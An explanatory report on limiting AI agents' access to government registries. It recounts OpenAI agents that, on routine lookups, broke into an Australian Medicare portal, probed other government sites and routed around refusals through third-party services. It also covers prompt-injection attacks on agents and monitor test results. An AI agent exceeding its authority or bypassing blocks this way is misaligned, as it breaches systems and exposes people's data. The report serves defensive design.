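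OpenAI was responsible for all of the longest part of the delay. It found the intrusion only because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, which led it to review what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then waited another 29 days to notify the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and company statements, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

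OpenAI also chose a poor channel, sending its email about a "security vulnerability" to an address for public tips about security flaws. Services Australia has a round-the-clock operations centre, but its staff checked this inbox once a day. The message waited almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to the Guardian as relayed by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

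Confirmation came five days after the email, about as long as it took in the Estonian photo theft. Here, though, the delay did no known harm because the agent had finished its work in June.

### Attempts on other government sites

Albanese named three other systems that the agents may have affected: the AIHW, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. The government did not believe the AIHW had been breached.

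On the day of Albanese's announcement, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published independent evidence about the AIHW. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public records of a service that opens web addresses on request and scans them for threats. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly. When ordinary lookups failed, they tried to exploit security weaknesses at three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library and the statistics site Data USA in May, and the AIHW on 20 and 21 June. All three attempts appear to have failed, although the public records are incomplete. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the AIHW to a group of agents that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own.

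Those June dates fall after the Medicare intrusion, but the tabled documents describe a failed attempt on the AIHW just before it, so agents probably tried the institute more than once. The earliest clear case of the detour, on 6 March, involved Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The agent asked for the data directly, then went through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program into a web address. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned such habits in training, but say their evidence does not prove it.

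A week later the lab reported on North America, also using records from a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that on 17 June, two days before the Medicare intrusion, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on civil rights in schools. The requests included one crude, unsuccessful attempt to bypass the site's filters. The traffic matches a question in a published web research test, which asks which of four states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The department said it had seen no impact on its services.

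Library and Archives Canada received 899 requests connected with divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of them carried attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. They also describe agents probing the websites of the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Some of this probing broke the sites' rules. They did not find that agents had obtained anything non-public in any of these cases. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) notes that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions by autonomous agents.

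Of several attempts, only the one on the Medicare portal is known to have succeeded. The tasks in these cases were routine lookups of publicly available figures. That makes the cases more worrying for registries than a security test that went wrong, because agents do many such lookups and official databases are an obvious place to look.

### What Australia has done since

Marles announced a taskforce to establish whether the intrusion broke Australian law and whether that law is suited to AI agents. Government agencies also began a rapid review. Neither appears to have published findings by early December 2026, so there is still no official explanation of the flaw in the portal or of why the agency had not noticed the flaw being used. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and the incident has strengthened the case for it. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data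 breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reported that the breach had also exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), an AAP report, states that by 29 September the government had begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. The government was also expected to require companies to report rogue AI agents, through a procedure involving the relevant departments and the ASD. OpenAI apologised, promised its own Australian task force, and offered to support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that in October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI and described new internal measures.

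A duty to report would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI three days from when it recorded the incident on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard on 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. To shorten the rest, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents in real time.

Criminal law may be less useful here than it was against the Dutch call-centre worker, who had opened the files on purpose. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the intrusion, and offences of unauthorised access usually depend on what a person knew or meant to do. The Australian government wants to bring charges if it can, but in late September it had not determined who was legally responsible.

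### Which limits could have acted

Services Australia had not granted this agent any permissions, so the agency had none to narrow. At most, the agent had the guest access open to every visitor. The limits that could have mattered were on the portal's server, on OpenAI's side of the connection, and in the monitoring at both ends.

The portal's software ran the agent's commands with its own rights on the server, so the agent could open anything the software's account could. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks authority has tricked it into using its own. The account needs to read the published statistics and save temporary files such as charts. It also has to read its own program files, so Services Australia could not have closed off everything the agent saw. But it probably did not need to list other files or create new ones outside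 the temporary folder. Fixing the flaw would have stopped this intrusion, and an account with fewer rights would also have limited the damage from the next, undiscovered flaw.

The public statements support the view that the agent did not reach patients' records, but they do not establish whether it could have. Patients were safe whatever the agent tried if no route led from the portal to the records. Otherwise, they were safe only because the question was about spending totals and the agent stopped when it did. The transfer of sensitive data to new platforms may reflect government doubts about the old arrangement, or it may simply be a precaution. For a registry, the most useful thing to learn from the taskforce is whether such a route existed, since many agencies publish statistics drawn from the same personal records that they must protect.

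OpenAI could have restricted what its agent was able to send over the internet. A list of approved websites would not have been enough, because the Medicare portal is a proper place to look for Medicare spending. The company would also have had to limit the kinds of request the agent could make, or stop it once a site had refused it several times. Transluce found that agents that could not open a page directly got other websites to fetch it for them. There is no sign that the Medicare agent did this, but any limit on network access has to cover indirect requests too. A registry cannot impose these limits itself. An agency can require them for an agent it has approved, but it has no say over a company's internal experiments, which may run without the safeguards of the public product.

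The ASD had published relevant advice on 24 July, five weeks after the intrusion and before OpenAI had found it. ASD (2026) warned that agents' autonomy, tool access and operating privileges together create openings for misuse and data compromise, and called for proper design and monitoring. This is sound advice for an organisation that runs agents, but the agent that entered Services Australia's portal belonged to another organisation.

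Monitoring could not easily have prevented an intrusion that lasted about an hour, before dawn, but it could have shortened the 83 days. Counting records would have helped in Estonia and Singapore, but it would probably have missed the Medicare agent, which copied little. A better signal is a run of refused requests followed by a command that no ordinary visitor would send, if the server logs it and someone is assigned to read the log. It is unclear whether the portal kept such a log. OpenAI must have had records of its agent's actions, because it reconstructed those actions in August, but it had not been checking the records as the agent worked.

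## How can a permission carry its own limits?

The software behind the Medicare portal used its own rights, which no visitor had, to act for a visitor. Registries usually grant access in a way that makes this error easy to make. They check each request against an access list, a record of which accounts may do what. In X-Road, for example, each data owner decides which organisations may use its services. The list shows that the municipality may read addresses, but the check doesn't cover the reason for reading a particular address.

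A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants specific rights over it, such as reading one dog owner's address. The clerk's program would send the token with its request, and the population register would check that the token is genuine and covers the request. The register would not need to look up what the clerk or her employer may do.

The idea dates to 1966, when two researchers at MIT described a shared computer that gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a block of stored data, and specified whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it as a program. A computation could start a subordinate one and pass on only capabilities it held, with the same rights or fewer. Passing on a permission with fewer rights than one holds is now called attenuation.

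Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and leave fewer programs to examine after a misuse. In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk can make and cancel reservations for passengers he can name, but cannot print a flight's passenger list, because the airline may want a police request for that list to go to a manager first. They also required the system to check every access to every object, so that passing one check doesn't give a program unrestricted access afterwards.

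### Hardy's compiler and the registry agent

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company whose customers shared its computers. One shared program was a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write in its own system directory because it stored usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, and it could, so the compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

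Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's, and soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

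Hardy argued that the problem arises because the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. In his solution, the company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file. A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability to supply for it, so typing the file's name does not let the compiler write to it.

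The same thing can happen in a benefits office. Suppose its AI agent uses an account that can read every record in the population register, because any resident may apply. A man whose former wife has moved away applies for a benefit. In the box for further information, he gives her personal number and writes that the office must confirm the other parent's current address in its reply. The agent treats this as part of its task and requests her record. The register finds the account on its access list and returns the address. The man had no right to the address, but the agent used the office's right to get it for him.

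Now suppose the office's case software, which does not interpret letters, obtains a token for the applicant's record when the application arrives and gives the agent that token and no other. The text may still mislead the agent, which still has the woman's number. But the number only identifies her record, and a request for that record fails without a token for it.

A common fix is to give the agent the same rights as the person it works for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permissions to reach something the user who started the task could not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. Limiting the agent to the employee's rights prevents this because the employee cannot open those records. But a benefits officer can already open everyone's record,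 so an agent limited to the officer's rights would still fetch the woman's address, and the paper's definition would not count it as a confused deputy.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a definition that fits registries better, in which injected text causes an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose, whatever rights the user has. To prevent this, the office has to tie the access right to the case as well as to the employee.

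Some computer scientists have doubted that capabilities add anything, because both systems can be drawn as one table with users in the rows and resources in the columns. An access list stores a column and a list of capabilities stores a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that the table leaves out how the systems work in use. With an access list, one party can name the resource while another supplies the authority, which is what went wrong at Tymshare. Access lists also need stable names, so administrators list user accounts rather than individual runs of a program. Capability systems can give every run its own rights, so two copies of one agent could work on two applications, each with access to different people's records. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally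 that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

Miller and colleagues also warn that capabilities do not rule out confusion. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can be misled as easily as Hardy's compiler. An office would recreate the problem on a smaller scale if it gave one run of an agent the tokens for forty open applications. Text in one application could steer the agent to use another applicant's token, so each application needs its own run and its own token.

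### Building a token that only gets narrower

On the MIT machine, the operating system could keep capability lists where programs could not tamper with them. A registry and an agency's agent run on different computers, so the token itself has to protect its limits from tampering. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that does this.

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a standard function that computes a short code from a secret key and a message. Nobody can produce the right code for a message without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. Birgisson and colleagues use each code as the key for computing the next code.

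Suppose that at 14:00 the population register gives the benefits office a macaroon that covers every resident. For one application, the office's case software narrows the macaroon to one person's address for 15 minutes. The register created the macaroon using K, a secret key that only the register knows, and an identifier, a random label that lets the register find K.

| Step | Who | Text added | New signature |
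|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register | identifier 7f3a | S0 = HMAC(K, "7f3a") |
| 2 | Case software | person = 1234 | S1 = HMAC(S0, "person = 1234") |
| 3 | Case software | field = address | S2 = HMAC(S1, "field = address") |
| 4 | Case software | time < 14:15 | S3 = HMAC(S2, "time < 14:15") |

The agent receives the identifier, the three limits in readable text, and S3, but not K or the earlier signatures. When the agent presents the token, the register looks up K, repeats the four calculations and compares the result with S3. It then tests each limit against the request. A limit that the register cannot evaluate counts as unmet, so a misspelt limit blocks access instead of widening it.

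A deceived agent cannot drop the time limit, because it would have to present the first two limits with S2, which it cannot work out from S3. It also cannot replace person 1234 with person 5678, because that would require S0. The agent can still add a limit, since that takes only S3, which it has. It can calculate HMAC(S3, "operation = read") and send the longer token with the new signature, and the register will accept it.

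An added limit cannot loosen an earlier one, because all of them must hold. If the agent adds "time < 18:00", the token still expires at 14:15. If it adds "person = 5678", the token works for nobody, since no record belongs to both people. These limits are secure only if the macaroon from step 1 is kept away from the agent, because with S0 the agent could choose different limits or none.

Checking the signatures takes very little computing time. In the 2014 Python prototype, it took less than a tenth of a millisecond. At the 140 queries a second that X-Road averaged in July 2026, that would be at most about 14 milliseconds of computing every second.

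A macaroon can also require fresh confirmation from another service, for instance that the applicant's case is open. The case software picks a new random key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon. The register can decrypt one copy, and only the case database can decrypt the other, which also contains the condition "case open". The agent sends the second copy to the database. If the case is open, the database returns another macaroon, signed with the new key and valid for perhaps a minute, and the agent presents both macaroons to the register. The register recovers the key from its own copy and checks the confirmation without contacting the database. This would enforce the link to a real case that CoronIT and Argentina's identity registry lacked, provided that a dishonest employee cannot open fictitious cases.

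According to *AIP* (2026), only the server that issues an OAuth permission can narrow it. An extension lets a holder exchange a token for a narrower one, but *CAPMAS* (2026) objects that every exchange requires a request to the server. With one agent and one registry, the extra request is a small burden, and it gives the registry a record of each narrower token. Narrowing without the server is more useful when agents hand parts of a task to other agents.

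### Withdrawal, theft and the power to issue

Saltzer and Schroeder described the main weaknesses of capabilities in 1975. If Doe gives Smith a capability and then realises the data are confidential, Doe cannot disable Smith's copy. Smith can also hand out further copies without Doe's knowledge. To find out who has access, someone would have to search the whole computer for copies. An access list handles all three problems better. An administrator can read it to see who has access, and deleting a name stops that person's next request.

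Miller and colleagues answered the first two objections. Doe can keep the option of revocation, which means withdrawing a permission so that further use of it fails, by giving Smith a capability for a go-between program that passes requests on. If Doe later switches the program off, Smith's capability and any copies of it stop working. Copying is limited because most capability systems let a program pass a capability only to programs it can already reach, so isolating a program stops it from spreading its rights.

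Both answers assume an operating system or programming language that keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues concede that the objections hold if capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and give away. A macaroon is such a key, because it is a string of characters that its holder can paste into an email. The two answers therefore do not resolve the objections for tokens that travel between agencies.

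An expiry time limits how long a token can be used. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that macaroons can be efficient enough to use with lifetimes of only seconds. A register can also store a separate key for each macaroon it issues. Deleting the key disables that macaroon and every narrower token anyone has made from it, but the register then has to maintain a database of keys. How long a token can safely last depends on what it covers. In 15 minutes, a program making one lookup a second could read 900 people's addresses with a token for all residents, but only one person's with the token in the table.

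Saltzer and Schroeder advised combining the two systems, with an access list for lasting decisions and capabilities that the computer derives from it for brief use. A registry could likewise keep a list of the agencies and officials who may handle each kind of case, and issue a short-lived token for each task. An auditor could then read the list to see who has access, and the agent would never hold an official's full rights.

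Anyone who presents a plain macaroon can use it, so theft needs a separate remedy. *Delegation Without Trust* treats stolen tokens as a different threat from deceived agents. Birgisson and colleagues let a macaroon include a limit that requires a message signed with a particular private key. A thief who finds the token in a log file does not have that key. The signature should cover the individual request, or the thief could copy the signature too.

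Binding a token to its holder does not protect against deception, because the agent that reads the misleading letter holds both the token and the key. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes the general point that proof of possession does not connect the use of a right to the request that justified it. In a presentation on macaroons, Madden (2024) showed that OAuth's own fields for expiry and for the holder's key can serve as macaroon limits, but also gave a practical reason not to use macaroons, which is that they lack a standard. The lack of a standard is a serious drawback for governments, whose agencies buy software from many suppliers.

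Some part of the system must still hold the broad right from which narrow tokens are made. In the example, the case software has a macaroon for every resident, so an attacker who took it over could make tokens for anyone, much as the intruder in Argentina could look up people through the health ministry's account. The arrangement is still an improvement because the agent that reads the letters does not hold the broad right. The case software does, and it is ordinary software that does not follow instructions in letters.

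Any service that can verify a macaroon can also issue one with any limits it likes, because both require the key K. This is harmless if the population register checks only its own tokens. But if Estonia's registers shared one key, the pet register could forge tokens for the population register. Tokens based on public-key signatures avoid this, because a service can check such a signature without being able to make one. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit, a token of this kind that also carries rules in a small logic language. Public-key signatures take more computing, but not enough to matter here. Birgisson and colleagues measured 458 microseconds for one common type of signature, against 2.8 for an HMAC.

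A token cannot correct the mistake of issuing it to the wrong person. Estonia's photo service, for example, would have issued valid narrow tokens to the forged identities. The limits in one token also don't restrict how many others the same person collects, so a registry has to keep that count itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on such accumulation as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

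### How much attenuation stops

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) is the clearest test of attenuation on AI agents. It uses a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every request against policy before it runs. The model can propose any action, but only the monitor can carry it out. Each capability is an entry in the monitor's own table, so the monitor can immediately revoke it and everything derived from it. The entry records the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the capability can be passed on. A request must match the entry on every point. The prototype has no expiry times, though Tran-Truong and colleagues say they could be added.

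Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office tasks, including sorting email, summarising contracts and reviewing code. The attacks used three routes and aimed to send data to an outside address, give another agent wider rights, or carry on after the user had cancelled the task. The monitor blocked all 45 combinations of task, route and aim, and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As the researchers acknowledge, this shows little more than that the software follows its rules, because every attack attempted something the grant excluded.

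Qwen2.5-7B proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. These are small models from 2024, and current ones probably resist more often, but the monitor's refusals do not depend on how easily a model is fooled. In a longer test, several agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. They leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. With the monitor, they also completed all 45 legitimate tasks.

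All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks without also blocking harmless comments if it decides from the holder, purpose, operation, declared kind of data and destination, without examining the content or its amount. If an agent declares the same details for a harmless comment and one that contains a secret, the monitor receives identical information and must allow both or block both. When the team treated every permitted destination as internal, the leaks fell to zero.

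An agent in a registry office can disclose protected data in its replies to applicants, even when its token is limited to one case. In a custody case, for example, the agent may need both parents' records and have to write to both parents. If the mother is keeping her new address from the father and his letter includes a request for it, attenuation does not stop the agent from sending it to him, because the token covers both records, the case is open and the father is an approved recipient. Attenuation protects only people outside the case. It also cannot ensure that a change is accurate. A permission to update one person's address works equally well for a false address, which other offices must then presume correct.

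A person or program therefore has to examine the content. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but blocked four of five legitimate actions, because those had to include the same data. They recommend combining capabilities with content checks and explicit decisions to release information. They accept that a stricter system for tracking who may read which data could narrow the gap.

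In one set of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the granted rights, DelegateGuard and a plain list of approved destinations let through the same three leaks. In ten further attempts, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to an approved destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them. Capabilities are therefore most useful to a registry when permissions change during a case, or when one office handles data of differing sensitivity.

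For registries, the most important result concerns the first grant, from which all the narrower ones derive. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to it, as an administrator might for convenience, and left the monitor unchanged, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed only because the user had already cancelled the task. Adding extra kinds of data to the grant instead caused no leaks in these tests, because the attacks still had no permitted outside address to send the data to. An agent that answers letters from the public always has such an address, so a well-written letter could extract data from any unnecessary field in its grant.

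## How narrowly can access to a registry be cut?

Before an office can limit an agent's access to the fields a task needs, it has to decide which those are. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to process child benefit claims, and the agent has to confirm that a child lives with the parent who applied. The population register holds both addresses, along with custody decisions, education and ethnic nationality. The office could give the agent every resident's full entry, the two addresses, or only a yes or no on whether they match. Any of these would let the agent finish the claim, but they differ greatly in how much a deceived agent could reveal.

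### Six limits on one lookup

A permission can be limited to specific people's records. In the earlier example, the case software wrote the applicant's number into the token. Limiting access to the child's record is harder, because the child's number comes from the application form and an applicant could enter another child's number. But the register already stores each child's parents, so it can allow access only to the records of the applicant and her registered children, whatever is written on the form.

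Limits on fields work best when the registry applies them before it sends anything. X-Road's templates do this, since a service that returns current addresses cannot return marriage details. An agency could instead fetch the whole entry and have its own software hide most of it from the agent, but then the full entry is stored on the agency's computers and perhaps in its backups.

Searching should require a separate permission from reading, because it lets an agent find records without already knowing whose it wants, including those of people it had no reason to look for. After the Dutch thefts, the GGDs restricted surname searches in CoronIT. An agent that works from case files containing personal numbers should rarely need to search.

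Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce, because a registry cannot observe why someone wants a record. But it can tie each purpose to a fixed set of fields. A request marked "child benefit" would then return addresses and dates of birth but never education data. The registry also logs the stated purpose, so an auditor can compare it with the case.

Time limits cover both how long a permission lasts and which years of data it opens. An agent that checks a current address does not need earlier ones. Long-lived permissions also become outdated. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose trading limit shrinks after its order is approved and queued but before the order goes out. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects an order approved under an old number. Shajari has tested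 this only in simulated trading, but registries face the same problem. If an official approves a change of address on Monday and the agent submits it on Thursday, the registry should check on Thursday that the case is still open.

The remaining limit is quantity, meaning how many people's records an agent may open in a day and in total, across all its tokens.

Even with all six limits, there may be no single narrowest permission. For example, to find out whether the child was living with the applicant on 1 January, the agent could read either the child's address history, which covers one person over many years, or the list of everyone registered at the applicant's address on that date. Neither permission contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A risk score can hide the choice. Microsoft's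 scale, for example, gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (separate functions of a service) and one that reaches 11.

### How permission languages express these limits

In its basic form, an OAuth scope is a short label, and each service decides what it covers. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) that such labels are sufficient for a request to read someone's profile but not for one to pay 45 euros to a particular merchant.

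Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with a structured list. Each entry has a type and can specify actions, kinds of data, the service's location and the identifier of a single record. A service can add its own fields. One example, modelled on a service that lets third parties assess a taxpayer's creditworthiness, gives access to one person's tax declaration for 2018 for 30 days. The server must refuse a request that contains an unknown field, so a misspelt limit blocks access, as it does with a macaroon.

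In this format, all values in one entry of a request combine. An entry that lists "read" and "update" next to "address" and "custody" therefore lets the agent change custody records, even if the office only wanted it to read custody and update addresses. To grant only those two rights, the office has to write two entries.

Health services have gone further towards a shared vocabulary. HL7, a standards organisation, maintains FHIR, a common format that divides health records into types such as Patient, Condition and Observation. HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines OAuth scopes for these types, and version 2 made them more precise. To let a program see one patient's laboratory results, a server can grant this scope:

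`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `patient/` | The records of one patient only |
| `Observation` | The type of record, which includes test results and measurements such as blood pressure |
| `.rs` | Read and search; the other possible letters are c for create, u for update and d for delete |
| `?category=laboratory` | Only observations in the laboratory category |

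In live systems, the last part of the scope also includes the official identifier of the list that defines the category. The health record system, not the scope, identifies the patient when the program starts, for example by taking the patient whose file the doctor has open, and sends the patient's number along with the token. A misleading letter therefore cannot change whose results the agent sees. If the scope begins with `user/` instead, it covers every patient the doctor can open, and if it begins with `system/`, it covers every patient the program's own account can reach.

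Some permissions are still wider than the task. An app that records blood pressure needs permission to create observations, and the basic form of that scope covers observations of any kind. A program with permission for one category can access every entry in it, including entries that also belong to another category. A wildcard covers all types of record, including types that the hospital adds later, such as genetic data. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out what certified record systems in the United States must support, requires scopes for categories such as laboratory results and vital signs. It also warns that people often choose "select all" when it is offered, so the app itself has to ask for less.

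| Limit | Basic OAuth scope | Rich Authorization Requests | SMART version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually whoever approved the request | Identifier field | One patient, whom the record system chooses at launch |
| Field | A label for a group of data | Data types | Type of record, plus category |
| Action | Part of the label | List of actions | Letters c, r, u, d, s |
| Purpose | Part of the label, if anywhere | A field the service defines | None |
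| Time | Lifetime of the token | Lifetime, plus fields the service defines | Lifetime; support for date filters is optional |
| Quantity | None | A field the service defines | None |

None of the languages in the table has a built-in limit on how many people's records a program may open, so a registry has to add one itself. The same word can also mean different things in different languages. Permission to write includes permission to read in one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples, but not in SMART. Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that OAuth has no standard way to tell whether one detailed request asks for less than another, so an agency that wants to pass on a narrower permission needs to know what each registry's fields mean. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard way for programs to look up these definitions, which they now get through separate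 agreements.

### Facts the agent cannot supply

Lodderstedt and colleagues also give an example inspired by Norway's health system, in which a physical therapist wants a patient's notes from another institution. The therapist's software sends the patient's number, the therapist's profession and department, and a reason, "Clinical treatment". A server can check the profession and organisation against official lists, but it has no list to check the reason against. If an AI agent fills in the request, the model writes the reason, and an agent acting on an injected instruction would give the same one.

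The registry therefore needs to check facts that somebody else has recorded. For a benefits claim, it can check for an open case in the case database. A hospital can look for a treatment relationship, such as an admission, a referral or a recent appointment. For the legal basis, the registry can consult its own agreement with the organisation, which lists the approved purposes and fields. HL7's *SMART Permission Tickets*, a working draft from 2026, includes a ticket that gives insurers settling claims access through a link to the claim instead of through scopes.

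These checks are weaker if the agent can influence the facts they rely on. An agent that can open cases, for example, can create its own justification for access. The same problem arises with the people attached to a case. If the office's software attaches everyone mentioned on a form, the man who entered his former wife's personal number in a benefit application has opened her record again, and every later check will pass. An official, or a rule based on what the register already holds, has to decide who belongs to the case. India avoids the problem by requiring a fingerprint from the person whose record an official looks up, but this only works when that person is present.

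### Emergency access and its overuse

When records lag behind events, a check that relies on them can block staff who need access. For example, an unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where she has no referral, appointment or earlier file. Many health record systems therefore let staff override the check and justify doing so afterwards, which hospitals call "breaking the glass".

Australia's national health record, My Health Record, lets patients protect their files with a code. According to OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, a report by the country's privacy regulator, staff may override the code if they reasonably believe that this is necessary to lessen a serious threat and that getting consent is impracticable. According to training material from the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, this access lasts at most five days.

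Use of the override grew from 80 times in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and a national audit found that staff had used it as intended in only 8.2 percent of instances, according to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) explains that 8.2 percent is the share of emergency accesses to records that had any access control set. In the other cases staff used the override when there was no control to bypass, perhaps from habit or confusion, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean mass snooping. These needless overrides make the few harmful ones harder to find. Government News quotes the audit as finding that some instances pointed to a possible breach of the law, and that neither the agency nor the health providers had reported any to the privacy regulator.

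Overrides in Norwegian hospitals were far more common. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in which 12,298 health workers, about 45 percent of the system's users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The ordinary rules probably did not match how the hospitals worked, so staff used overrides routinely. So many people are unlikely to have been facing emergencies or snooping. Nobody can review that many exceptions with much care. Spending five minutes on each of 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours.

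An AI agent should not hold a break-the-glass override. An obvious way to deceive it is to write a letter that falsely describes a medical emergency, and the agent could use the override hundreds of times before the first review. A nurse or doctor can use the override instead and pass the agent the one record it needs.

### Answers in place of records

A registry can often confirm a detail about a person without releasing the record. India's Aadhaar has done this on a huge scale. A bank or agency sends an Aadhaar number with a name, a fingerprint or a one-time code, and the authentication service replies yes or no. In 2018, sellers traded logins to a separate search portal that displayed names and addresses. Yes/no answers protect people only if the same login cannot also fetch the record by another route.

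The benefits agent could ask the register whether the child and the applicant share an address, and the tax office whether the applicant's income is below the legal limit, and receive only a yes or no from each. This also protects the mother in the custody case. A narrow token could not keep her secret address out of a letter to the father, but an agent that has received only a "no" does not have the address.

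Digital wallets, phone apps that hold official documents, can let citizens prove facts about themselves without the recipient querying the registry. In one common design, the issuing authority computes a short code from each field of the document together with a random value, and signs the list of codes. To prove her age, a citizen has the wallet send only the field "over 18" and its random value. The recipient recomputes that field's code and checks that it is on the signed list, but learns nothing about the other fields from their codes. This is called selective disclosure. A benefits office using it would need no standing access to the registry for that fact, although a document in a wallet can be out of date and the citizen has to take part.

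Austria limits what agencies can learn by combining their data. Estonian registers share one personal number, but each sector of Austrian government, such as tax or health, has its own identifier for each resident. A one-way function computes this identifier from a secret source number and the sector's code, so nobody can work backwards from it to the source number. An agent that copied the tax sector's files could not match them to health files by identifier. When one sector needs data from another, it gets the other sector's identifier in encrypted form, which it can pass on but not read. The protection is incomplete because names and dates of birth still match across files, and a benefits agent that receives data from several sectors has already combined them for the case it is handling.

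An agent can also reconstruct a protected record from yes/no answers if it chooses the questions. Suppose it may ask whether a person was born before any date it chooses. A century contains about 36,500 days, and each answer can halve the range, so 16 questions are enough to find the exact date of birth. Seventeen are enough to find an income of up to 100,000 euros to the nearest euro. The registry can prevent this by fixing the question. If the agent can ask only whether an income is below the legal limit for child benefit, it learns only that fact, however often it asks.

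### What a daily quota is worth

Suppose a country of 1.3 million people gives its benefits agent an always-on account that covers every resident. At 50 queries a second, someone who had deceived the agent or stolen its login could copy one entry for each resident in a little over seven hours. If the copying began at 6 p.m., it would finish before 1:30 a.m., so an alert read at 9 a.m. might help catch the thief but would come too late to stop the copying.

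Limiting the agent's account to people with open cases reduces the number of entries a thief can copy. If the office has 3,000 open cases, someone who steals the account can copy those applicants' entries in a minute, but then has to wait for new applications. With a quota of 200 people a day, copying the same entries would take 15 days, and the account could expose at most 200 people for each day until someone notices.

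| Time until someone notices | Standing account | Open cases only, 200 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 million people | 200 |
| 5 days, as in the Estonian photo theft | 1.3 million | 1,000 |
| 83 days, as with the Medicare portal | 1.3 million | 16,600 |

The last figure, 16,600 people, assumes that enough cases pass through the office. That is just over one percent of the population rather than all of it, but it would still be a serious breach. The quota gives the registry time to detect the theft but does not stop it, and the extra time helps only if someone is looking. With the standing account, even detection within a day would be too late to protect anyone.

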